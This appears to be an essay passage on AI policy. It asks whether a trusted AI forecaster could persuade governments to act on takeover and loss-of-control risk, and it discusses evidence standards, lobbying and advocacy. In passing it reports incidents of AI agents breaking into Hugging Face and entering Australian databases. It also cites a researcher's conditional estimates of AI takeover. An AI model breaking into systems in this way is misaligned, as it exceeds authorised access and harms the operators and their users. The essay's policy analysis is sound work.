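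Lobbyists have more regular access than forecasters do. The essay cites a count of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The count does not show what anyone asked for, and companies sometimes ask for regulation, as Altman and Amodei did at the UN. Bengio acknowledged to the Council that many people suspect such warnings are a marketing stunt. A predictor with no product to sell would help most in countering that suspicion.

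Comparing countries might eventually separate some of these causes. If incidents influence governments more than general warnings do, Australia will probably act sooner than similar countries that haven't had an agent enter their databases. If it doesn't, the speeches after the summer's incidents probably overstated how much the incidents changed policy.

### How much evidence to wait for

Governments might reasonably say they are waiting for better evidence. Rishi Bommasani, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argue that policy should rest on evidence and help produce it. They want governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterward, require more openness from companies and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

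Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof delays regulation and leads governments to neglect dangers that are hard to study. AI companies control much of the relevant evidence, and tobacco companies once postponed regulation by demanding more proof. They distinguish rules that limit what developers may do from rules that reveal information, such as requirements to register models and report incidents. Rules that reveal information need little prior evidence because their purpose is to provide it.

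Both groups would support disclosure rules now, and the summer's incidents strengthen the case for them, since OpenAI and Anthropic had to report much of what happened themselves. The groups differ more over what a government should do if the evidence stays unclear. The UN panel said in July that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

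Deciding to wait also requires a probability. Suppose that restricting agents for a year costs $200 billion and removes that year's risk of a disaster worth $50 trillion. Waiting a year for a better study then makes sense only if the risk during that year is below

200 billion ÷ 50 trillion = 0.4%.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores anything the study might show about later years. But an official who refuses to act without firm evidence is in effect assuming that the risk of waiting is low. A predictor's forecast could give the official reason to doubt that assumption before the study was finished, if the official accepted forecasts as evidence.

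### If political will is the bottleneck

The CeSIA essay argues that governments already know enough to act. Its author believes that companies are neglecting well-known precautions and that enforcing these would remove much of the danger. The author estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI, and would therefore put extra effort into meeting officials instead of doing more research. CeSIA itself meets with officials, so the author tells readers to discount the argument.

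Only one of the 1,534 written submissions that organizations sent to the UN's global dialogue on AI mentioned "takeover". In the US Congress, one author counted 40 members who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, a number that had doubled about every five and a half months. At that rate, a majority of the 535 members would have done so about 15 months later. However, the author counted only about three members who pushed for safety even when it meant some personal sacrifice.

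The essay attributed low awareness partly to the fact that nothing the public could easily understand had happened yet. The world then learned how agents had broken into Hugging Face, which partly tested that explanation. Far more officials now talk about losing control of AI, but binding limits have not followed. Vance had read a detailed scenario and Kratsios had heard Bengio in person, so both had a serious introduction to the problem. Their reasons for holding back were competition with China and opposition to global governance.

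Conditional forecasts already exist too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated a 45% risk of AI takeover if the world continues roughly as it is and 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement. He has since lowered his estimate of how much an agreement would help. His figures have the same form as the 30% and 2% that a predictor might give, yet no government has adopted such an agreement. Perhaps officials never saw the estimates, or saw no reason to trust them more than anyone else's. A predictor with a proven record would help officials trust its forecasts, but it wouldn't help get the forecasts in front of them.

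Suppose that 1,000 officials matter, advocates have spoken seriously with 400 of them, and a quarter of those were convinced.

| | 25% convinced | 50% convinced |
|---|---|---|
| 400 officials reached | 100 | 200 |
| 800 officials reached | 200 | 400 |

Doubling the number of conversations helps as much here as doubling the share of officials each one convinces, and doing both helps more than the two gains added together. A better forecaster would therefore make advocacy more effective, but advocates would still have to bring its forecasts to officials who had never asked for them.

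Governments would probably need to hear an AI forecast's warning more than once. According to one essay, officials are persuaded by hearing the same message from several independent people. Copies of one predictor would count as a single source, so more officials would probably be persuaded if separately trained predictors, or human experts who had examined the forecast, reached the same conclusion.
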